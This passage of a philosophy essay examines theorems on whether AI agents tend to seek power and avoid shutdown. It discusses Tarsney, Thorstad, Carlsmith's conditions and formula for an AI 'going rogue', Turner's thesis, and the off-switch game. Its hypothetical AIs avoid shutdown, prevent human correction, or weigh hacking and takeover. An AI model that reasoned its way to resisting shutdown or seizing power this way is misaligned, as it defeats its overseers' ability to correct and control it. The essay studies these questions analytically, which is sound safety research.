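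With the new door, AIs that want A or B choose the hub. An AI that wants Off and cares only about the final outcome is indifferent between going to Off directly and going through the hub, so it chooses each with probability 1/2. An observer with credence 1/3 in each goal gives the hub a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. An observer with credence 0.8 in Off gives it 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. In general, the probability is 1 minus half the credence in Off. This is more than 1/2 for everyone who isn't certain that the AI wants Off, so they all agree that the hub is the more likely move, even if they give it different probabilities.

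Proposition 2 concerns a stronger relation that Tarsney calls interiority, where one set of lotteries lies strictly inside another, so that the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction. Suppose one option gives Off, A and B a probability of 1/3 each, while another lets the AI raise any one of them to 0.4, leaving 0.3 for each of the other two. An AI that wants A takes the second option because 0.4 is more than 1/3, and an AI that wants Off does so for the same reason. An AI that likes A and B equally and only wants to avoid Off also takes it, because it can get a combined probability of 0.7 for A and B instead of 2/3.

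The proof generalizes this. An agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes has a best lottery in the smaller set. Moving a little probability in that lottery from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more produces a lottery it prefers. If the move is small enough, the new lottery is still in the larger set, because the larger set surrounds the smaller one. Every such agent therefore takes the more powerful option, so interiority is absolutely convergent. Tarsney states the result for random agents, but the proof uses only the fact that they care about something. An observer who is sure that an AI wants something and maximizes expected utility will therefore make the same forecast whatever their credences about what it wants.

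Such an agent would even give something up for the better position. In the example, an AI that wants A would accept any risk below 1/6 of ending up with something worthless to get the second option, since 5/6 of 0.4 is 1/3. Tarsney mentions this in reply to Gallow's complaint that one can define power so that it is trivially useful, which makes the claim uninteresting. He grants that his first two proofs are elementary, but replies that they also show when agents will give something up for power, and that they cover familiar examples. For example, a destroyed agent has exactly one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then surviving keeps that lottery among its options.

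He also admits that real options will rarely be related in either way, because nearly every choice rules out something that another would have left open. In the original example, going to the hub rules out Off. Propositions 3 and 4 cover such cases by first allowing outcomes to swap labels, much as Turner and colleagues do.

In Proposition 3, one position's lotteries include a relabelled copy of the other's. Tarsney's observers treat outcomes alike, so the agent is as likely to prefer the original lotteries to the copy as the copy to the original. Adding further lotteries to the copy can't make it worse, so the position with more lotteries is at least as likely to be the agent's choice, though not necessarily more likely. Suppose one branch gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other branch lets the agent choose between 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Swapping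 outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first branch's only lottery into one of the second branch's two, so the second branch counts as more powerful. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first branch, and an agent with the opposite preference would take the second even without the additional lottery. The two preferences are equally likely, so the agent is equally likely to take either branch.

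Proposition 4 restores the strict result by requiring the relabelled copy to lie strictly inside the larger set. Some agents are exactly indifferent between the smaller set and its copy. They must prefer the larger set to both, because it surrounds the copy and so offers something slightly better. If such an agent's utilities change by a tiny amount, so that it slightly prefers the smaller set to the copy, it still prefers the larger set to either. These agents would have preferred the smaller set if the larger set had been only a copy of it. They occur with positive probability, so an agent is more likely to prefer the larger set, which is the more powerful position, than the smaller one. Some agents will still prefer the smaller set because they like its particular outcomes best.

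Unlike Propositions 1 and 2, the permuted versions depend on symmetry. In the original example, an observer with credence 0.8 in Off doesn't treat the outcomes alike, so Proposition 3 doesn't affect that observer's forecast, which is still that the AI will probably enter Off. The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to any observer, but they compare arrangements that the observer may not believe in. Tarsney's permuted results are about the observer's own forecast, but only for observers who have no reason to favour one outcome over another. His relations also leave some pairs of positions unranked, and he proves that any relation of this kind must do so.

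He expects them to matter most for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any expected utility maximizer, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. The hub with the extra door is a small example, since an AI there can reach any of the three end states.

### More power without being the better move

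Turner and colleagues' measure leads to the same conclusion about that hub. Whether the AI wants Off, A or B, it can reach its goal from the hub in one step, so the scaled value is 1 under each goal and the average is 1 whatever the observer's credences. Off's expected power is still the observer's credence that the AI wants Off. This equals the hub's expected power if the observer is certain that the AI wants Off, and it can't exceed it. No observer ranks Off above the hub, so there is no need to count arrangements.

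Yet an AI that wants Off and has γ = 0.9 goes straight there, because it collects 9 by entering Off at once and only 8.1 by going through the hub. Tarsney's agent tossed a coin at this point because it cared only about the final outcome, but an agent that discounts the future gets less by taking the detour. The optimality probability of continuing is therefore still 1 minus the observer's credence in Off, as it was before the door was added. All observers rank the two positions the same way or see a tie, but they disagree about the AI's next move exactly as much as they did in the original example.

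Turner illustrates the difference with a choice of education, an example he credits to his co-author Rohin Shah. A school leaver can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school gives more power because its graduates can still go to college afterwards, so all three careers remain possible. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, the best career requires college two times out of three, and in those cases the school leaver should go straight to college.

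This has the same structure as the environment in which Turner and colleagues found expected powers of 3/4 and 2/3 but optimality probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. If the reward in each end state is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4, which is the expected power of trade school, and the best of two averages 2/3, which is the expected power of college. The extra option raises trade school's average but doesn't make it more popular among people who want the other two careers.

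The example corrected Turner's first interpretation of an earlier theorem, which was that agents seek out the states with the most power. Shah and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out that the theorem didn't show this. Some powerful states are too far out of the way, so where an optimal agent tends to go depends on where it starts. A result about forks still holds. If two actions lead to separate sets of long-run possibilities, and one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, then with γ = 1 the action that leads to the larger set tends both to be optimal and to seek power. The original three-goal example is such a fork because neither side leads back to the other, but it stops being one when the door from the hub to Off is added.

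### When dynamics make observers agree

In these examples, what holds whatever the observer believes is usually a ranking of positions, while forecasts still depend on the forecaster's beliefs. In some physical systems, forecasts depend less on those beliefs, and the examples behind Myrvold's epistemic chances show how.

His simplest case, which goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, is a wheel with a large even number of equal sectors, alternately red and black. Somebody spins it at a speed that nobody knows precisely, and the question is whether a fixed pointer will be on red at a given later time. Robertson and Franklin (2024) tell a similar story about a roulette table in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, their review of Myrvold's later book. Alice and Bob agree almost exactly on the probability of red, even though Alice thinks every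 speed within a certain range is equally likely and Bob thinks the speeds follow a bell curve around one that the croupier favours.

For a wheel without friction, a theorem that Myrvold cites gives the size of the remaining disagreement:

`|probability of red − 1/2| ≤ π · V / (2 · n · T)`

Here n is the number of sectors and T is the time since the spin. V measures how bumpy a person's credences about the speed are. Myrvold compares it to a hike along the graph of those credences, where V is the total height climbed plus the total height descended. Suppose Alice spreads her credence evenly between 1 and 2 radians per second. Her graph rises to 1 and falls back to 0, so her V is 2. If Bob's bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, it peaks at about 4, so his V is about 8. With 36 sectors and a wait of 100 seconds, Alice's probability of red is within 0.001 of 1/2 and Bob's is within 0.004.

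The two people agree because a tiny difference in speed can change the result from red to black, so any smooth spread of credence over speeds covers many that lead to red and about as many that lead to black. The resulting probability counts as an epistemic chance if every credence function that a reasonable person could have, given the available information, leads to nearly the same value. The agreement can fail if someone's credences have many sharp spikes, for example at exactly the speeds that lead to red. It also holds only for some claims, such as which colour comes up, because the laws of motion preserve differences between the two people's credences that a fine enough measurement could reveal.

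Robertson and Franklin identify two senses in which such a probability is objective. People come to agree on the prediction, and it hardly varies with their starting credences. Tarsney's Proposition 2 passes both tests, since everyone who is sure that the AI cares about something gives the more powerful option a probability of 1. The expected power of the hub with the extra door also passes, though it isn't a forecast. The forecast in the original three-goal example fails because it varies with the observer's credence in Off. Counting arrangements doesn't help, because a theorist moves the observer's credences from one goal to another only on paper, whereas the wheel's motion physically carries neighbouring speeds to different colours.

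Forecasts about an AI could still converge more modestly. If a hub leads to a thousand end states, and Off is the only one it doesn't lead to, then every observer whose credence in Off is at most 0.01 will give at least a 0.99 probability that the AI's first move is to continue, however they spread the rest of their credence. Whether observers converge in this way depends on whether a reasonable person could have a high credence in Off. At the roulette table, Alice and Bob have no reason to think that the croupier can aim for red, so spiky credences would be odd. But developers do aim for particular goals, and someone who has watched them try to build an AI that accepts shutdown may reasonably have a large spike at that goal.

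Observers who agree on a forecast for one AI may still not share a view of anything Myrvold would call a chance. In his coin example, someone who is certain that the coin is fair and someone who finds every possible bias equally credible both give heads a probability of 1/2, but they give two heads in a row probabilities of 1/4 and 1/3, respectively. The same can happen with two AIs from one developer. One outsider thinks that each AI gets its goal independently, and another thinks that both have the same goal, whatever it is. Both outsiders give the first AI a probability of 2/3 of continuing, but they give probabilities of 4/9 and 2/3, respectively, that both AIs will continue.

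### Who decides what counts as a state

Counting arrangements requires a list of states. Myrvold recalls that Laplace first defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases, then added that the cases have to be equally possible. Critics of the power-seeking theorems have raised a similar worry about how outcomes are divided into states. In Pac-Man, losing to the red ghost counts as one state, so avoiding the ghost leaves more options open. If a modeller instead treated losing as a vast number of different states that merely look the same to people, the count would favour running into the ghost.

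Turner once thought the theorems depended on such subjective choices, but he later rejected the idea. He argues that the AI's design determines what the states are. Developers decide what the AI observes, such as the picture on the game screen, and what its outputs do, such as moving the player. If the next screen depends only on the current screen and the AI's action, these decisions and the rules of the game determine the whole model. The claim that there are five googolplex versions of losing to the red ghost is then a false claim about the program, and anyone can check it.

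One critic answered that this only moves the subjectivity to the choice of design. A developer could give the AI a much cruder view of the game, with one state for starting, one for losing and one for surviving happily, and then survival would no longer offer more options than losing. Turner replied that it is a matter of fact which design developers use, though he didn't claim that only one design is correct. He said a forecaster who doesn't know the design should assign credences to the possible designs, and then to the AI's goals given each one. This seems right, but it means that observers can also be uncertain about the design. Two people can both count correctly and still disagree because they expect the AI to have different states.

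Another critic proposed adding a complete record of the AI's past actions to every state, leaving the rest of the world unchanged. Different courses of action then never lead to the same state, so if the AI always has the same number of actions available, the possibilities branch out equally everywhere. When rewards are independent and identically distributed over these enlarged states, every state has the same expected power. The same would apply to a chatbot whose state is the text of the conversation so far, and Turner accepted that optimal behaviour in that case shows no general tendency towards power.

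He explained that the enlarged states allow many more goals. A goal can now reward any sequence of actions for its own sake, and spreading credence evenly over the enlarged states gives such goals very large weight. An observer who believed in the original distribution should carry it over unchanged, with goals that ignore the record, and would then make the same forecasts as before. The choice of states therefore changes forecasts only for observers who rely on the rule of "treating the states alike", because it changes what that rule means.

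Thorstad's Dreamland case challenges the same point, but with states that someone actually builds. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the AI can never leave once it enters. Within the network, the AI can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, its options contain a relabelled copy of the options everywhere else, and the theorem that favoured avoiding shutdown now favours entering Dreamland.

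A small example shows the reversal. Eight dream states, which the AI can enter directly from the start, replace Off, while A and B stay behind the hub. If a reward of 1 is placed at each of the ten end states in turn, it is in Dreamland eight times and behind the hub twice. An observer who gives all ten end states equal credence expects the AI to enter Dreamland with probability 0.8. An observer who thinks an AI would hardly care which dream state it is in may keep a credence of 1/3 for "wants to be somewhere in Dreamland", and so expect the AI to continue to the hub with probability 2/3, as before. Turner's reply about design does not show which observer is right, because both accept that there are eight dream states.

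Thorstad offers defenders of the theorem two options. They can accept that most AIs would enter Dreamland, in which case developers can easily fix AIs that resist shutdown by teaching them about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated AI would notice how similar the dream states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but points out that defenders who give it can no longer argue by counting states. If eight similar states can be worth no more to the AI than one, the fact that shutdown is only one state is no evidence that the AI will avoid it.

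The second answer is better, and anyone who interprets the goal distribution as credences can give it, since credences can reflect which differences an AI is likely to care about. The proposed remedy also looks doubtful. It would work if training spread goals evenly over whatever states there are, because most AIs would then want one of the dream states, but it would not affect an AI that already wants A. That AI gets 8.1 by going through the hub and nothing in Dreamland, however many states developers add there.

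## How a fact about most goals can help explain one AI's action

### An AI that prefers shutdown

An AI that wants A ignores the dream states, just as it ignores the outsider's credences. Thorstad generalizes this point into an objection, which he calls "motivational inertness", to the power-seeking theorems. He argues that an AI acts on its own values, so we learn little about what it will do from what it would do if someone shuffled those values among the states.

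Thorstad's example is an AI that can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can't leave a room after entering. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. On the right, the AI can stay in either inner state or move between them. On the left, it can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other on the next step. Thorstad makes shutdown worth 3 per step, each inner state on the left worth 2, each inner state on the right worth 1, and the start and the two entrances worth 0. This AI shuts down, because no other state gives it more than 2 per step.

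If shutdown swaps values with an inner state on the right, the list can become (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and the AI goes right. If shutdown swaps with an inner state on the left instead, the AI goes left. These eight numbers have 1,680 different arrangements. For an AI that cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them, or about 19 percent. Most arrangements favour staying on, as the theorems imply, but this AI shuts down because its values are in one of the 321 arrangements that favour shutdown.

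Thorstad rejects the suggestion that this AI is just lucky to prefer shutdown. On that view, it could easily have had almost any of the other arrangements, so developers who train many similar AIs should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. He thinks this is the most natural way to understand the worry behind the theorems. In his own case, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reverse arrangement is mathematically possible, but he doesn't find it plausible that he could easily have had it, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If he could also blackmail or murder her, the share of arrangements that favour a crime would rise from a half to three quarters, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one. He says much the same of the AI, especially if its other options involve grievous harm to humanity. To rank shutdown above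 those options, it would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data.

Thorstad is right that the number of arrangements doesn't measure how easily an AI could have had them. His optimism about AI is less well supported, because it assumes that training instils values about as reliably as a decent upbringing does. He concedes that the theorems' model doesn't include training, so it can't support either side on this point. He also describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could actually carry it out.

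### Details that made no difference

The best reply to the objection that a fact about most goals is inert concedes that the AI never thinks about rearrangements of its values. The AI's actual goal causes its action. The fact about most goals helps explain that action by showing that the details of the goal didn't matter, because many other goals would have led to the same action.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives an everyday example. Someone who must get to a random point on Earth as quickly as possible will probably start by driving to the nearest airport. Suppose a traveller who is going to Lisbon does this. The traveller drives to the airport in order to reach Lisbon, and an average over destinations plays no part in the decision. But nothing special about Lisbon explains the drive, since the traveller would also have driven to the airport to reach Cairo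 or Lima.

Philosophers have worked out in some detail when a fact of this kind explains something, though the works cited here are not about AI goals. Jackson and Pettit dispute the common assumption that a more fine-grained explanation is better, other things being equal, and defend a coarser kind they call program explanation (*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, 1992). Pettit defines the underlying relation in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*. A general property programs for an effect if the specific fact that realizes it produces the effect, and any other possible realizer would have produced it too.

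In the three-goal example, one such property is wanting something beyond the hub. An AI with this property wants either A or B, and it continues to the hub in both cases, so the property programs for continuing. Wanting one of the three end states does not program for continuing, because an AI that wants Off has that property but does not continue.

Pettit's definition requires every realizer to produce the effect, so a majority of goals isn't enough. The AI's move makes sense because its goal belongs to a class of goals that all require the hub, however small that class is. Suppose the AI could enter a thousand end states directly from the start, with only A and B beyond the hub. Continuing would then be best for very few goals, but we could explain just as well why an AI that wants A continues.

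A property can program for an effect even if part of it is irrelevant. For example, wanting something beyond the hub while having a serial number that ends in 7 programs for continuing. Pettit excludes such cases with a stricter notion, on which a property makes a difference to an effect if its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence. The combined property doesn't make a difference, because an AI with a different serial number may still continue. Simply wanting something beyond the hub does, because the only AI in the example that lacks this property wants Off and never continues.

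Wanting A fails the stricter test, since an AI that doesn't want A may want B and still continue. The AI's actual goal does produce the move, and changing that goal to Off would change the move. But the result suggests that "it wanted something beyond the hub" is informative in a way that "it wanted A" is not.

Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, reaches a similar view in a different way. He thinks explanations describe causes, but that a good one leaves out causal details that affect how something happens but not whether it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes his procedure as starting with premises about the causes that together entail the event, then removing or weakening them as long as what remains still entails it.

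For the AI that wants A, the full premises are the layout, a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 in A and 0 everywhere else, and an optimal choice. We don't need the exact discount rate or the size of the reward to explain the first move, because it is the same for any discount rate between 0 and 1 and any positive reward. We can also weaken "wants A" to "wants A or B". We still need the premises that the AI chooses well and that A and B lie beyond the hub.

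How far the claim about the AI's goal can be weakened depends on the event being explained. Explaining why the AI then left the hub for A requires the goal A itself. An AI that wanted B would have gone the other way, so what the two goals have in common no longer explains the move. This second move also gives up power, since the AI can never leave A. Turner makes the general point in his post by comparison with consumers, who earn money to spend it.

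Strevens also limits which causes an explanation may group together. A rock and a sonic boom can each break a window, but he wouldn't accept "a rock or a sonic boom" as an explanation of why one broke, because the two processes are physically too different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether physics offers a principled way to judge similarity. It also cites the philosopher Potochnik's observation that scientists seem happy to apply one set of equations to very different pairs of predators and prey. Still, some such limit seems sensible for AI. Wanting A and wanting B are similar causes if the AI plans a route to its goal in both cases. A reflex that sent the AI to the hub just as reliably would be a different sort of cause.

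The philosopher Elliott Sober disagrees that leaving out detail improves an explanation. He argues that extra detail at worst explains too much, and that the lower-level details are what produce the result. The reply to Thorstad is compatible with this, since it keeps "the AI wanted A" and adds that B would have had the same effect. The addition is valuable on James Woodward's view, also described in the encyclopedia, that an explanation should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

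In philosophy of biology, a robust-process explanation shows that the same result would have come about in many other ways. A detailed record of every chase in which lions caught a zebra would not show that slow zebras would have fared badly in almost any other series of chases. For an AI's move, robustness depends on which other goals the AI might really have had. Suppose that 99 out of 100 possible goals lead through the hub and the AI has one of them. Its move is still less robust than that count suggests if the developers nearly used a training method that would have made it want Off, because it would then have moved differently. Thorstad points out that an AI that seeks shutdown isn't lucky just because a large number of arrangements avoid shutdown. Similarly, that large number doesn't make an AI's move to the hub inevitable.

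### Four AIs and one hub

The reply works better for some AIs than for others. Two goals outside the original three help show this. One AI values power for its own sake, so in this small world it gets a reward of 1 for being at the hub and nothing anywhere else. Another wants A but is averse to power, so it gets 1 per step in A and −10 for the step it spends at the hub. The last column of the table shows what each AI would do if a door led straight from the start to A. All four AIs have γ = 0.9.

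| What the AI cares about | First move | First move with a door to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | continue to the hub | take the door |
| Off | enter Off | enter Off |
| being at the hub | continue to the hub | continue to the hub |
| A, but strongly dislikes the hub | enter Off | take the door |

The general fact adds useful information about the AI that wants A. The AI would make the same first move if developers retrained it to want B, so if the move worries them, they need to change more than that detail of the goal.

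The same fact holds for the AI that wants Off, but it has no bearing on what that AI did. If a software fault sent this AI to the hub, the fact could even mislead investigators. Knowing that most goals favour the hub, they might conclude that the AI was after something beyond it and stop looking for the fault. When the AI enters Off, the fact shows at most that this choice depended on its goal, because either of the other two original goals would have changed it.

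The AI that values power for itself is harder to diagnose because its first move is what an observer would expect from the general fact. It gets 0.9 by continuing and nothing by entering Off. But the usual argument treats power as a means to some other goal. Turner's post begins with three goals: making paperclips, turning webcam pixels blue and making people look happy. It suggests that all three favour resisting shutdown and gaining computing power, although none of them rewards gaining resources for its own sake. An observer who thought the power-valuing AI was pursuing some other goal in this way would expect it to skip the hub once there was a shorter route to that supposed goal. With the door in place, the AI that wants A does skip the hub, but the power-valuing AI still goes there.

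The AI that is averse to power avoids the hub, even though it wants A as much as the first AI does and the hub is the only way to get there. Going through the hub would bring it 8.1 from A, as before, but the step at the hub would subtract 10 × 0.9 = 9, for a total of −0.9. Entering Off brings 0, so it enters Off. If it disliked the hub less, at −1 instead of −10, it would go through the hub for a total of 7.2. The general fact that the hub is useful for most goals would then help explain the move, although a full explanation would include the dislike that A outweighed.

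### From usefulness to pursuit

The aversion to the hub plays the same role as Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank, so an explanation of a power-seeking action has to include everything the AI weighed against the power.

The fact also has to fit the scale of the action. Thorstad distinguishes seeking some power from seeking so much that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want some money, far fewer would rob a bank, and very few want control over all of humanity. Most would find such control unappealing even if they could get it. He argues that the theorems mainly support a claim about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad finds that they offer no extended argument for this. In their sense of power, even an AI that puts itself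 in the best possible position to save the whales is seeking power. So even if the hub's usefulness explains why an AI continued to the hub, it may not explain anything as drastic as a takeover.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risk of AI takeover, admits that he left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. In a 2025 essay, he sets out the conditions on an AI's agency, motivation and incentives that must hold before it "goes rogue", his term for seeking power in problematic, unintended ways.

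The agency conditions require that the AI can plan, acts on its plans, sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and considers at least one rogue plan. The motivation conditions require that it cares at least a little about what happens in the world, over a period long enough to both gain the power and use it. For example, an AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help in principle.

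The incentive condition is that the best rogue option must be better, by the AI's own lights, than the best alternative. Carlsmith breaks this comparison into the chance of success and four attitudes. Satisfaction is how good the AI finds the best alternative. Ambition is how much it values the power it would gain. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and failure aversion is how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails. He leaves the comparison informal, but one simple way to write it, with p for the chance of success, is

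`go rogue if p · (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) · failure aversion > satisfaction`

His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company by hacking into its payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live on the run. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the money is worth 10 to her on the run, having lied and stolen reduces that to 7, failure is worth −8, and her present life is worth 1. The theft is then worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 8 = −0.5 to her, which is less than 1, so she keeps her job. If her chance of success were 0.9, the money would be just as useful to her, but the theft would be worth 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 8 = 5.5, and she would steal it.

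On this account, the general fact about goals mostly concerns ambition, which is only one part of the comparison, so it explains more when the other parts matter less. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover relies on such a case, a superintelligent AI that could take over the world very easily in many different ways. This AI needn't worry about failure and can probably find a route that its inhibitions permit, so it needs only to see some additional value in having taken over. For AIs without so large an advantage, the comparison could favor takeover or not. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because useful assistants need most of the same abilities. He finds it much less clear that the incentive condition will hold by default, even for superintelligent AIs.

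### Reasoning from goals to means

The most important of these conditions for the reply is that the AI's plans drive what it does, because the explanation of why the AI continued assumes that it went to the hub in order to reach A. Carlsmith points out that a language model might be capable of planning even if planning doesn't determine its output.

Suppose training rewarded an AI each time it passed through the hub, and the AI acquired the habit of going there. It would keep going there without comparing A with Off. The hub's usefulness might explain why the developers rewarded that route, but the AI wouldn't be going there because the hub was useful. If the way from the hub to A were closed, an AI that plans and wants only A would no longer have any reason to prefer the hub to Off, while the habitual AI would keep going there until further training changed the habit.

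Turner disowned the practical use of his post over the same issue, the relation between training and goals. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he objected to the post's picture of reward functions and warned that the post would probably harm readers' intuitions about alignment research unless they had already absorbed his later post, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

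The original post treats a reward function as something that people might give an agent, which then acts optimally for it. It uses what "most agents" do to mean what has a relatively high optimality probability. Turner later stressed that reward is a signal that shapes a system during training. If so, counting reward functions doesn't tell us how many different goals training might produce. A developer could know exactly which reward a system had received and still not know what goals it had, or whether it had any in the relevant sense.

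This objection is serious for forecasts of what trained systems will do, but less so for explanations of a single action. If an AI wants A and plans its route, it goes to the hub because A lies beyond it, and it would have done the same for B, whatever rewards it received in training. Turner's note also refers to follow-up work, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, which doesn't rely on optimal policies and treats reward functions more realistically. But the original theorems assume that the AI has a goal and chooses the best means to it. Anyone who explains a trained system's behaviour by what most goals would require has to find evidence in that system for both assumptions.

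## When uncertainty does change what the AI does

### An AI that has yet to learn its goal

In the examples so far, every AI has been certain of its goal, and only observers have been uncertain. But an AI can also be uncertain about which goal it should have. In that case, a probability distribution over goals can be part of how it chooses its actions.

Suppose an owner picks one of the three end states and builds an AI whose actual goal is to reach it. The AI learns which state the owner chose only after its first move. As before, γ is 0.9, and the AI gets a reward of 1 for each step in the chosen state and nothing elsewhere.

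If the AI gives each state a credence of 1/3, entering Off has a 1/3 chance of being right and going to the hub has a 2/3 chance, because by then the AI will know whether to turn to A or to B. Entering Off is worth 9 × 1/3 = 3 and continuing is worth 8.1 × 2/3 = 5.4, so the AI continues. With a credence of 0.8 in Off, entering Off is worth 7.2 and continuing is worth 1.62, so the AI enters Off. The AI switches at a credence in Off of about 0.47, slightly below a half because going through the hub takes an extra step.

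The outsider got the same 2/3 and 1/3 as the expected power of the hub and of Off. The AI uses essentially the same formula, but the credences are now its own. If its credence in Off rises from 1/3 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, its move changes, so its credence passes the difference-making test that the outsider's failed. Sometimes the AI's credence is the most informative part of the explanation. If the owner picked A and the AI went into Off, the AI's belief that Off was probably right explains the move, while the owner's choice does not explain it.

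Uncertainty alone isn't enough, though. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a standard result that an agent that can't learn anything more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the candidates were its known reward function. With equal credences, that average is 1/3 per step in each end state. An AI that will never find out the owner's choice would therefore get 3 from Off and 2.7 from going through the hub to A or B, so it would enter Off. The hub is better only for an AI that expects to learn something it can use there.

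### Preferring a longer menu

Economists have studied the same pattern in people. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considers choices among menus from which a person will later pick one thing. Many people booking a restaurant in the morning would rather have both fish and steak on the menu that evening than either alone. Someone who is sure of wanting fish has no reason to prefer that menu to one with only fish.

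Kreps starts with a ranking of menus in which each menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. He adds a consistency condition. If steak adds nothing to a menu that already has fish, it still adds nothing when the menu also has soup. For a finite number of items, he proves that anyone whose ranking meets these conditions chooses as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes:

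`value of menu M = sum over future tastes s of the highest u(x, s) among the items x in M`

Here u(x, s) is the value of item x under taste s, multiplied by the probability of that taste. The hub is a menu containing A and B. If the possible tastes are for Off, A and B, each with probability 1/3, the formula gives 2/3 for the hub and 1/3 for Off.

An observer who sees an AI keep its options open can model it as if it were uncertain about its goal, but needs other evidence to say that uncertainty is the reason. The AI might simply like having options and value each menu by the number of items on it. It would then rank menus the same way as an AI that expects to want exactly one item and thinks each equally likely.

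The observer also cannot infer the AI's credences from its choices among menus, because halving the probability of a possible future preference and doubling its stakes leaves every menu's value unchanged. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, show that a richer set of choices makes the possible future preferences essentially unique, but probabilities can still be traded off against stakes.

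Preference for flexibility compares a menu only with the smaller menus inside it, so it ranks the hub against Off only when the hub has the extra door to Off. With that door, an AI that will learn its owner's choice at the hub can reach the right state whatever the choice was, which is worth 8.1. Entering Off at once is worth 9 times the AI's credence that the owner chose Off, so the AI should go to the hub unless that credence is above 0.9.

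### Balancing present reward against expected power

The AI in these examples knows when it will learn its goal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), considers an AI that doesn't know this. A human and an AI assistant both see the state of the world, but only the human knows the true reward function. The assistant starts with a goal distribution D over the possible reward functions. At a random time, the human tells it the full true reward function, and it acts optimally from then on.

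The assumptions are strong. Before that moment, the assistant can't learn anything about the true reward. The human's actions don't affect the world, and the timing of the message doesn't depend on anything the assistant does. Theorem 3.9 of the thesis adds that the message has the same probability p of arriving at every step, that the possible rewards are bounded and that γ is strictly between 0 and 1. Until the message comes, the assistant can then do no better than to act as if it had the reward function below and a discount rate of (1 − p)γ:

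`R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*_R(s)], with R drawn from D`

The first part is the average reward for being in state s now. The second is how well the assistant could do from s if it learned its true reward there, averaged over D. This second part is expected power before the subtraction and rescaling in its definition. The assistant therefore weighs present reward against its ability to pursue whatever goal it turns out to have, and the relative weights depend on how likely it is to learn that goal soon.

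Suppose the AI with equal credences hasn't learned its owner's choice when it makes its first move. Entering Off is worth 3, as before. Continuing is worth 2.7 + 2.7p, where p is the probability that the message comes at the hub, so the AI should continue if p is above 1/9. Two AIs with identical credences about their goals can therefore make opposite moves because they differ in when they expect to learn more. If the AI could also stay at the hub, an AI with p = 0.2 would go there and wait for the message.

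Turner compares this to an Uber driver with no passenger, who may drive to a spot from which many likely customers are within easy reach. He also uses the theory to interpret a method that penalizes an AI for changing its ability to pursue other goals. In a version of the result, the weight on lost ability is p/(1 − p), the odds of learning the true reward at a given step. An AI that expects correction soon should therefore put more weight on keeping its options open. (The thesis remarks at one point that the weight grows as p approaches 0, but it shrinks.)

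The assistant in the theorem has no reason to interfere with the human, because nothing it does can hasten, delay or prevent the message. Turner warns that real environments may be different. An AI that shares a world with people might stop them from correcting it so that it can pursue its current objective, or it might wander too far for them to reach.

### When uncertainty leads to deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a case in which the AI can prevent correction. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It wants to maximize the human's utility but doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

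A rational human lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. Waiting is therefore always at least as good as acting at once or switching itself off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U might be positive and might be negative.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the calculation with an example from Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors. An assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60 percent chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

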